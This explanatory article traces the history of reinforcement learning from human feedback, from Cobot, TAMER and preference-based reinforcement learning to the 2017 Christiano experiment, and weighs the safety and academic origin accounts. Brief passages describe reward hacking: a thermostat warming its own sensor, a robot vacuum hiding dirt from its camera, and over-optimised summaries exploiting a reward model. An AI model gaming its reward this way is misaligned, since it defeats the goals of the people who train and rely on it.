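# Where reinforcement learning from human feedback came from: AI safety, academic research, and the dispute over its effects

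## What RLHF is and what the rival accounts claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have used it on their own language models.

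The origin of RLHF is disputed. On one account, researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI invented it. On another, they applied a years-old academic technique to larger systems. People care about the answer because they also disagree about the effects of AI safety research. Some cite RLHF as the most useful thing that research has produced, and others as the clearest case of it speeding up AI.

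### Goals that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains it with the example of a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns one point if the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, training shifts it towards the actions that earned points, until it follows a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room falls below 70. Researchers call the rule a policy and the formula that assigns the points a reward function. The goal appears only in the reward function, so training doesn't account for anything the formula omits.

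A thermometer can measure this goal, and the formula takes one line. If the owner instead wants the room to be comfortable, nobody knows how to write the formula, because comfort depends on damp, draughts, the hour and who is sitting by the window. A partial formula can do harm, because training favours whatever earns points most easily. If the sensor hangs right above the heater, the system can score very well by warming the sensor while the room stays cold. Yet the owner can easily tell which of two evenings was more comfortable. RLHF uses people's ability to recognise a good result even when they can't write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the work at the centre of the dispute, made the same point about robots that clean tables or scramble eggs.

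### The three-step recipe for language models

A language model fresh from its initial training continues the text it is given, with no particular tendency to write well. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

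*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, established the standard method for turning a pretrained language model into one that follows instructions.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the model to reproduce them word by word. This step teaches the model to answer at all, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

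Next, the developers fit a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then take a copy of the fine-tuned model, alter its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it to predict the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model's prediction is

P(people prefer A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

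The last step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm, most often one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Compared with the thermostat's problem this one is stripped down: one prompt, one answer, one score, and then a fresh prompt that has nothing to do with the last. There is also a brake. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

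R = r(answer) − β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after the imitation step, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The further the model drifts from its starting point in order to please the reward model, the more it pays.

The brake is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, based on a limited sample of it. Past a certain point, raising the reward model's score produced summaries that people judged to be worse. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the same experiment, gives an example. A 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. One over-optimised summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing.

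RLHF is now one of several training methods in use. Lambert describes it as one component of "post-training", alongside imitation and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Two accounts of the origin

OpenAI's researchers gave the safety account themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they call RLHF an "alignment technique", meaning a way to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems". They present InstructGPT as the latest step in a research programme that they trace from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues through papers from 2019 and 2020.

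In its strongest form, the account is that a group of people who feared powerful AI would pursue the wrong goals looked for a way to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down. In 2017 they had a method working on video games and simulated robots, and it taught more complex behaviour than anyone had previously taught a machine through human feedback. They then applied it to language models. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2020 summarisation paper, and Christiano led the team that did the summarisation work. On this account, earlier academic work had not produced a method that anyone could use on a modern system. The blogger Scott Alexander includes a popular version of the story in his list of effective altruism's achievements.

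On the academic account, AI safety researchers did excellent engineering on an idea that other people had already developed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the best statement of this view. It traces RLHF "in its modern guise" to preference-based reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn behaviour from comparisons or rankings instead of numerical rewards. Two groups, one around Riad Akrour and the other around Weiwei Cheng, introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011, and by 2013 the field had a formal framework and a preliminary survey. Christiano and colleagues (2017) wrote of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it that "this basic approach has been considered previously". They named scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural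 networks, as their key contribution.

Proponents of the rival accounts barely contradict each other. Kaufmann and colleagues say almost nothing about why anyone did the work, and they readily call RLHF an early step towards aligning AI with human values. OpenAI's researchers don't claim that comparing behaviours was a new idea in 2017. Much of the dispute arises because the sentence "RLHF came from AI safety" is vague.

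### Four claims in one sentence

That sentence can mean that the technique was new, that the motive was safety, that the people who worked on it belonged to the AI safety community, or that the technique would not have come soon without them. Someone can consistently believe that safety researchers, motivated by fear of misaligned AI, adopted an old technique that others were about to scale up anyway. Each claim also requires different evidence, and people on both sides tend to prove one and then assume another.

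Whether the 2017 method was new depends on how its algorithm compares with earlier ones in what judgements each collects from people, what it fits to them, and how it uses the result. The answer also depends on publication dates, but not on the researchers' intentions.

The best evidence of motive is what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. Later recollections count for less, since ChatGPT's success gave some people a reason to claim a role in RLHF's origins and others a reason to play that role down. The early documents tend to give both safety and better performance as motives. Christiano and colleagues connect the difficulty of writing reward functions to worries about misalignment, and in the same introduction say that overcoming it would greatly expand the impact of deep reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced the summarisation work as "part of our work on safety"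 and added that in the short term it wanted to see whether human feedback would improve performance on useful tasks. Stiennon and colleagues describe their methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about misalignment. Safety was probably a partial motive for most of this literature. Published statements of motive are also self-presentation, so private or unpolished documents, where they exist, deserve extra weight.

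Whether the people involved belonged to the AI safety community is a question about their careers, employers, funders and friends. The community has no membership list, and its edges are blurred. The 2017 paper's acknowledgements show how safety and academic researchers overlapped. Victoria Krakovna and Owain Evans, who both work on AI safety, read drafts. So did Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who co-wrote a 2016 paper on learning from scored behaviour that Christiano and colleagues list among their academic forerunners.

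The last claim, that RLHF would not have come soon without safety researchers, is about something that never happened, so no document can settle it, but we can check whether others were close to developing it. Lambert notes that an older academic method gained a neural-network version just a year after the 2017 paper. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Böhm and colleagues, who had learned a reward function from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries and trained a summariser against it. These findings make a long delay less likely without ruling one out. "Soon" also has to be defined, because a one-year delay would have had very different consequences from a ten-year delay. Arguments about credit and blame depend mostly on this counterfactual claim, which has the weakest evidence of the four.

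### Where the name came from

Kaufmann and colleagues treat the history of the name as evidence of which work descended from which. They say that the term RLHF came later, as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning", and cite papers from 2021 and 2022 and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. They also say that the 2017 paper used the older academic term, and conclude that the two names were interchangeable.

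The first part is correct, since the abbreviation appears nowhere in the 2017 paper. The second part is wrong, because "preference-based reinforcement learning" appears only in the paper's reference list, in the titles of three works by other people. Christiano and colleagues themselves refer to "learning from human ratings or rankings" and "reinforcement learning from preferences". They use the modern name once with an extra word, "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but to describe experiments by earlier academics, whose algorithms they considered less similar to their own.

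The slip does little to weaken the academic account, which is better supported by the 2017 paper's plain statement that it followed an existing approach, but it does remove an argument based on vocabulary. The older literature had no single label either. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, used the term "evaluative reinforcement", and as late as 2020 *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* classified its method as "Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward".

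Language-model researchers also used varying terms. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI wrote of "human preferences" in the title of their 2019 paper, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote of "human feedback" and "reward learning". Of the sources that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for the new term, the oldest is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021), from the AI company Anthropic. It spelled out "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and cited the 2017 paper. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper used the abbreviation in March 2022. A month later, another Anthropic team put the full phrase in a title, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The ChatGPT announcement then brought the term to a wider public. An earlier use may yet turn up,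 but the researchers who spread the name worked at AI companies, did so more than four years after the 2017 paper, and traced the method to that paper alone.

That citation habit has shaped the origin story, because a reader who looks up RLHF is sent to 2017 and has no obvious reason to look further back. Lambert's textbook describes the 2017 work as "introducing RLHF", although it names TAMER as a forerunner. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) is more careful, saying "first popularized" and citing Knox and Stone. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) wrongly credits Christiano and colleagues with introducing a reward model coupled with PPO, a pairing that comes from later work with language models. The 2017 work used two other algorithms, one for the Atari games and one for the simulated robots.

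### Who the inventor is depends on the definition

On a broad definition, RLHF is any method in which a learning agent gets its objective from human judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues define the term this way. Their table of what it covers includes comparisons and rankings, as well as approval and disapproval of single actions, numerical scores, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. This definition includes all of preference-based reinforcement learning, along with much older work. The earliest paper they list on learning from human rewards, by Charles Isbell and colleagues, dates from 2001. The broad definition therefore implies that safety researchers did not invent RLHF, regardless of how the algorithms differ.

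*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls RLHF "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains" and begins its history even earlier, with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a French textbook that advised readers to weigh goods and evils by their probability. This is a reasonable way to study the method's hidden assumptions, but it doesn't help assign credit, because any invention can be traced to earlier ideas if the history goes back that far.

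The narrow definition of RLHF requires a reward model fitted to human judgements and a policy trained against that model. Each further requirement changes the date given for RLHF's origin.

| What counts as RLHF | Earliest candidate | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Any learning of behaviour from human judgements | Isbell and colleagues | 2001 |
| A learned model of the human's judgements guides the agent | Knox and Stone | 2008 |
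| The agent's objective comes from comparisons | Akrour and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | 2011 |
| A neural-network reward model fitted to comparisons, with deep reinforcement learning | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 |
| The same, starting from a pretrained language model | Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 |

Kaufmann and colleagues define the term broadly but restrict their survey to methods that learn a reward model and then train a policy with it. That restriction is sensible for history too, because it gives a historian a specific mechanism to look for in old papers. Some cases are still hard to classify. TAMER learns a model of the trainer's judgements, but the agent acts on the immediate predicted reward and does not plan ahead. Akrour's group fitted a reward function to comparisons and optimised it, in small problems where the reward could be a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.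 The real disagreement about the algorithm between the safety and academic accounts is whether replacing that sum with a neural network makes a new method or a larger version of an old one.

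## Learning from human judgements before 2017

The oldest program that could be called RLHF, in the broad sense, was Cobot, a character in an online chat room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues ran it in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual mansion with nearly five thousand active accounts, and described it in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2001). Every few minutes Cobot took one of nine actions, such as quoting the sports pages, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Regulars already hugged and spanked Cobot, so the researchers counted hugs and spanks as weaker rewards and punishments.

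The person supplied a number, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used as the reward. The algorithm learned a separate policy for each user, in the form of weights linking features of the social scene to the nine actions. Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. In five months, 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times. Most gave too little feedback to reveal any preference. One regular, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and strongly liked roll calls, and the policy for User M came to choose them 99% of the time.

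Even so, the average reward fell over the five months. Users stopped rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they liked, and their tastes probably changed as the novelty wore off. Reinforcement learning normally relies on a steady source of reward, which is hard to get from people because they get bored.

A model of the person's judgements gets round this, because it can keep producing scores after the person has left. Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, built such a model with Bradley Knox. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested their system, TAMER, on two tasks. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone reasoned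 that the agent does not need to plan ahead, because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads before pressing the key.

At least a quarter of the human trainers couldn't program. Nine people taught the program Tetris. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines, when the other learning programs in the comparison had hardly started. Nineteen people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, a toy problem called mountain car that is common in this literature. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action, so Knox and Stone spread the feedback from each key press over the car's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. TAMER's advantage was its fast early learning. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines of Tetris, but only after thousands of games.

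### Two papers in the same volume

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same move earns less approval later. People don't need a fixed standard to say which of two runs was better. In 2011 two groups published methods based on such comparisons in the same volume of a European machine-learning conference's proceedings.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small, cheap robots. A swarm's goal, such as exploring an arena together, belongs to the whole group, so it is hard to express as a reward for one robot. An expert also cannot demonstrate the right behaviour by steering a single robot, but someone watching can tell which of two attempts went better.

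In their method, the robot shows an expert a run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the program fits a score to the rankings. The robot then tries out variations on its policy by itself, looking for one that scores well and differs from what the expert has already seen, and shows the best it finds. In one test, a simulated robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to get through a maze. With the learned score, it reached the far end after showing 39 runs on average. A search that used the expert's preferences directly, with no learned score, needed 140.

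*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng and colleagues, 2011) approached the problem from preference learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with rankings. The paper's program starts from a situation, tries each available action, follows its current policy to the end, and notes which action led to the better outcome. From many such results it learns to rank the actions in new situations, and its next policy takes the top-ranked action. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012) formalized this approach. According to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), the 2012 version predicted the preferences with a neural network, which compared actions rather than scoring behaviour, so the field was using neural networks before deep learning.

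In this second line of work, the program derived the judgements from numerical results it could already observe, not from a person. One of the test problems, choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, shows why comparisons can be useful even when numbers are available. A numerical reward must include a value for the patient's death. Wirth and colleagues note that an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms and that any finite value is arbitrary. Comparisons don't require such a value, because a treatment that the patient survives can rank above one that the patient doesn't.

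Akrour's method is much closer to RLHF than Cheng's, because it produces a score for behaviour, which a separate search then maximises. The reference lists fit Kaufmann and colleagues' view that the two groups worked independently. The 2011 paper from Akrour's group doesn't cite Cheng's, although their 2012 paper does.

### The closest ancestor, step by step

That second paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), is the best one to compare with later RLHF. The acronym stands for "Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning", and "active" means that the program chooses which questions to ask.

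The agent's policy is a small neural network. A person watches a run of the agent under one setting of the network's weights, then says whether it was better or worse than the best run so far. The person gives no feedback other than this one judgement per run.

Next, the program updates its estimate of what the person likes. It groups the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters, each standing for a typical situation, and describes a run by a list u of the fractions of time spent in each. The estimated utility of a run is a weighted sum,

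J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

and the program looks for weights w that

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, subject to J(better run) − J(worse run) ≥ 1 − ξ for every comparison.

The goal is to find the smallest weights that put each preferred run at least one point ahead. The ξ terms, which can't be negative, measure how far the weights fall short of this on each comparison, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count.

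Suppose a robot's readings fall into three clusters: facing a wall, crossing open floor and standing near a charger. The best run so far spent half its time at walls and half on open floor, so u = (0.5, 0.5, 0). A new run has u = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and the person prefers it. The smallest weights that put the new run one point ahead are w = (−2.5, 0, 2.5). After this single answer, the program rates time near chargers as good and time at walls as bad. Open floor has a weight of zero because the two runs spent equal time there.

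The last step is to choose what to show next. The obvious candidate is the policy with the highest utility under the current weights, but situations that no run has visited yet have a weight of zero, so the program would see nothing to gain from finding them. Akrour and colleagues instead fit the weights twice for each candidate, once as though the person had preferred it (w⁺) and once as though the person had preferred the old best run (w⁻). The candidate's value is then the average, over the runs it might produce, of

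J⁺(candidate) / F(w⁺) + J⁻(old best) / F(w⁻)

where J⁺ and J⁻ are the utilities under the two sets of weights. F is the quantity minimised in the fitting step, and it comes out higher when an imagined answer sits awkwardly with the earlier ones, so dividing by it gives less say to implausible answers. The formula approximates how good the better of the two runs will turn out to be. A risky candidate can therefore earn a showing if it might be excellent. The agent runs the winning candidate, the person answers, and the loop starts again.

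The test problems were small. The policy network had 37 adjustable weights for mountain car and 397 for the cancer problem, where the policy set a dose each month for a year. The rival method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. It found the best policy on its second attempt in the cancer problem and after about seven in mountain car. APRIL matched it after about 15 comparisons in both problems, without any demonstrations. That is impressively few, but the "expert" making the comparisons was a formula. In the cancer problem it always chose the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months, so its answers were never uncertain or mistaken.

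*Programming by Feedback* (2014), which the same three researchers wrote with J.-C. Souplet, allowed for mistakes in the person's judgements. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the person always picks the better of two runs if they differ by more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct choice falls linearly to 50% for equally good runs. The threshold is unknown, so the program averages over its possible values. The method also estimated utility for each step of a run, which makes the learned function behave like an ordinary reward function, and it improved the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method. By then, academic work had combined a reward learned from comparisons with a model of human error and conventional reinforcement learning, though the reward was still linear in its features.

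### Comparing short clips

A whole run is a lot to judge at once, and a person may dislike it only because of one bad stretch. Akrour's group mentioned this problem in both of its early papers but left it for later. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) based their method on short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their program runs two policies from the same state for a few steps each, and an expert picks the clip closer to the behaviour they have in mind. Clips lasted ten or twenty steps in most tasks, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the bicycle-balancing task.

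What their program learns is a probability distribution over policies, with no reward function anywhere. It assumes that the expert has a target policy θ and tends to choose the clip that looks more like it:

P(expert prefers A to B) = Φ([d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)] / σ)

Here d is the average distance between a clip and what the target policy would have done from the same start, σ sets how error-prone the expert is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the clips are equally far from the target, the expert is equally likely to pick either. The program draws many candidate policies that fit the answers so far and acts on the most probable one. The method works only with a sensible measure of the distance between behaviours, and Wirth and colleagues object that defining one is hard in many domains and takes a lot of expert knowledge.

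Wilson and colleagues tested their method on four standard problems, with policies of 12 to 100 parameters. Choosing the questions carefully helped much more in some problems than in others. In mountain car, 50 questions chosen for how much their answers would change the program's estimates did as well as more than 500 random ones, many of which showed two clips that were hard to tell apart. In acrobot, where a two-link robot has to swing up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so careful selection could add little. An automated expert with a hand-designed target policy answered all the questions.

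### What the researchers wanted it for

These researchers wanted to solve practical problems with agents and robots. Isbell and colleagues hoped to make a chat-room character that people would find useful or amusing, and expected hand-written rules about when it should speak to become outdated as tastes changed. Knox and Stone wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach machines, and the machines to learn in fewer attempts. Wilson and colleagues were thinking of complex robots whose desired behaviour is hard to specify or demonstrate but easy to recognise. Cheng and colleagues wanted agents to learn from more kinds of feedback. The funding also came from conventional sources, including a European swarm-robotics project for Akrour's group and the US Office of Naval Research for Wilson's.

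None of the papers on Cobot, TAMER, APRIL, its 2011 predecessor or Wilson's short clips mentions risks from advanced AI. Knox and Stone come nearest, when they write that a self-driving car shouldn't learn by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. But they are worried about accidents while a system is still learning, not about a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goal. A talk that Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) prepared for a meeting in Reykjavik was about swarm robots with limited computing power, though its title, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, would fit an AI safety workshop today.

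The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues is a partial exception. It opens with four reasons why reward functions are hard to design. The first is "reward hacking", in which an agent earns its reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up the dirt so that its camera can't see it. The survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Christiano, Dario Amodei and others. So the safety researchers had some influence on the academics, at least on how they explained why their subject mattered.

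This earlier work counts against the view that the idea behind RLHF came out of fear of powerful AI. People who wanted better robots and chat-room characters had run into the same difficulty, that the goal is easier to recognise than to write down, and had found similar remedies. The work counts much less against the claim that safety researchers made the idea usable on a large scale. That claim depends on how far the earlier methods could have gone by themselves.

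### An organised field with small problems

By 2013 this was a recognisable field. A European conference that year hosted a workshop on "Reinforcement Learning from Generalized Feedback", for which Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote a preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They complained that it was still unclear what preference learning was and how it related to other reinforcement learning tasks.

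The full survey of 2017 brought the two founding groups together, with Akrour and Fürnkranz among its authors. Wirth and colleagues submitted it in December 2016, six months before Christiano and colleagues posted their paper, and revised it in November 2017. It gives the field a common mathematical framework and sorts methods by whether people compare actions, states or whole trajectories, and by whether the program learns a policy, a predictor of preferences or a utility function. For methods that learn a utility function, it describes a general loop in which the program generates some trajectories, asks the expert about a pair, fits a utility function to all the answers, improves the policy against it, and repeats. The tables in the revised version list the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues as one of these methods.

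The same survey reports that nearly all the methods had been tested only on classic toy tasks, where a program derived the "human" preferences from a numerical score that the experimenters already had. The better methods needed between 5 and 40 preferences to solve these tasks. The experiments described above fit this pattern.

| Work | What the judge supplied | Who judged | Amount of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
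| Isbell and colleagues (2001) | Rewards and punishments | 254 chat-room users | 3,171 events |
| Knox and Stone (2009) | Approval and disapproval | 9 people for Tetris, 19 for mountain car | Most Tetris trainers stopped within five games |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011) | Rankings of whole runs | A formula | 39 runs for the maze |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012) | Better or worse than the best run | A formula | About 15 answers to match the rival method |
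| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Choices between short clips | A program with a target policy | 25 answers for acrobot, 50 for mountain car |

Researchers collected scores from real people but usually generated comparisons with formulas. A method that works well with a formula's consistent answers may work badly with a tired person's. In one exception, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried preferences on a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In another, described by Wirth and colleagues, a robot arm used people's preferences, sometimes with numerical ratings, to learn how to hand a bottle to someone sitting, walking or running. The arm improved steadily, but it is unclear how many preferences it needed.

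A second limit was that the learned function depended on how behaviour was described. Most of the utility functions were weighted sums, so someone had to find features for which a weighted sum made sense, which usually took expert knowledge. The clusters in APRIL were meant to avoid this by using the robot's sensor data, with the experimenter choosing only how fine to make them. But the number of clusters can grow exponentially as they get finer, which Akrour and colleagues called the main limitation of their approach. Methods that allowed more flexible functions existed by 2016, but they required a lot of computation as the number of dimensions grew.

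The survey describes how Wirth and Fürnkranz applied these methods to chess. They drew preferences from the symbols that commentators use to mark good and bad moves in databases of professional games. The learned evaluation of positions came close to a near-optimal handmade one, but it used only 15 features, all defined in advance, and the best results took 2.12 million preferences. That is too many to collect by showing clips to a person and waiting for an answer.

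Many of the methods also depended on conditions that a real environment doesn't offer. Wilson's program needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state. Others needed to know exactly how the world responds to each action, or made the agent try a great many policies between questions. The methods often needed only a small number of human answers but a very large number of trial runs.

### Two genealogies

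Kaufmann and colleagues trace the 2017 work and the language models that followed back to this field. Two of them, Eyke Hüllermeier and Paul Weng, had worked in the field, and Hüllermeier co-authored Cheng's 2011 paper. They have firsthand knowledge of the research and some stake in its being remembered, but the dates and algorithms support their account.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick go back much further to explain where RLHF got its assumptions. They trace the idea that a single number can stand for what somebody wants from the *Port-Royal Logic*, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasure and pain, to economists' theory of utility. They trace the habit of treating good behaviour as the maximisation of a total reward through psychologists' experiments on trial and error and the control theory of the 1950s.

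Their history is useful for finding weak points. In their survey, for instance, Wirth and colleagues rely on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to say that a single utility score always exists if every pair of trajectories can be compared. Yet someone might be unable to rank a quick, jerky movement against a slow, smooth one. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on a utility function dealt with such cases properly. Anyone who fits a single reward to human choices makes the same assumption.

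The evidence that these projects influenced one another varies in strength. There is strong evidence that Cobot influenced TAMER, since Stone worked on both and Knox and Stone explain how their method differs from the earlier one. Akrour and colleagues also say that they adapted APRIL's way of choosing questions from research on online recommendations and on helping people find the image settings they want. But the papers by Akrour's group in 2011 and 2012 cite neither Cobot nor TAMER, and neither does Wilson's, so these papers give no evidence that preference-based reinforcement learning descended from TAMER. Similar ideas can also arise independently, as when Akrour's and Cheng's groups published theirs in the same volume without one having taken them from the other. An earlier, similar idea was available to later researchers, but showing that they used it requires a citation that says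 what they took, a shared author, or a detail of method too specific to be a coincidence.

We also can't tell from a genealogy what the field would have done next without safety researchers, though the survey contains one hint. Wirth and colleagues propose that "recent successes from deep reinforcement learning" could lead to more complex policies, including ones that work directly from sensory input. If they wrote this in December 2016, the academics had seen the next step before anyone published it, but they may have added it in the November 2017 revision, after reading the paper that took that step.

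## The 2017 experiment: what it took over and what was new

In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind extended learning from human feedback from small problems to deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents to play Atari games from pixels and to move simulated robots with many joints. The agents never received the game's score or any other programmed reward. They learned what to do only from people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one.

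The main obstacle was the amount of practice that deep reinforcement learning needs. An Atari agent in the experiment trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, which was more than anyone could score. The 5,500 comparisons for each game covered about five hours of footage, roughly 0.5 per cent of the agent's play, so a learned reward function had to score the rest.

### Three processes at once

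Christiano and colleagues used one neural network for the policy and others for the reward function, and ran three processes side by side.

One process is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts in the game or simulation, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The researchers used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for the robots. They kept the settings that already worked well for ordinary rewards, except the one that controls how much the robots explore.

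A second process cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" answers. The third process trains the reward networks to predict the person's choices. The three processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the person decides.

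The questions were frequent at first and became less frequent as training went on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random. The early answers gave the reward networks a reasonable start, and the later ones corrected them as the agent reached new situations.

The researchers also removed other clues about the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle, and in the racing game Enduro they also covered the speedometer. Simulated robots normally restart when they fall over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers replaced the restart with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

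### From choices to a reward

A reward network gives a score, r̂, to each moment of a clip. To predict which of two clips a person will prefer, the program adds up the scores within each clip and calculates

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp Σr̂(clip 1) / [exp Σr̂(clip 1) + exp Σr̂(clip 2)]

The language-model recipe uses the same formula, with one score for each answer. The formula is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. It is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

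Suppose the scores add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. The one-point lead gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the clips. The follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), gives the corrected probability as 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the original probability. This lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%.

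The correction matters more when one clip looks far better than the other. The uncorrected formula would then give the worse clip almost no chance of being chosen, so one mistaken choice could badly distort the scores. With the correction, that chance never drops below 5%.

Training adjusts the networks to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(person prefers clip 1) + μ₂ log P(person prefers clip 2)]

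The sum runs over the comparisons, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. In the example, with the corrected 71%, the loss is 0.35 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.23 if they choose the second, so an unexpected answer changes the networks more.

A person's choice between two clips doesn't show which moment decided it. But the same network scores every moment of every clip, and the easiest way to fit thousands of choices is usually to give high or low scores to the events people care about, such as the ball getting past the paddle.

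Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores after putting them on the same scale. They also used this ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions of the person's choice differed most. It would therefore choose a pair in which the networks gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred over a pair in which all three gave it 60%, even though the outcome of the second pair was also uncertain. The researchers called this method a crude approximation to asking the most informative question.

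### What the agents learned

For most tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied the comparisons. They spent three to five seconds on each one, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and gave them a short guide to each task. The contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

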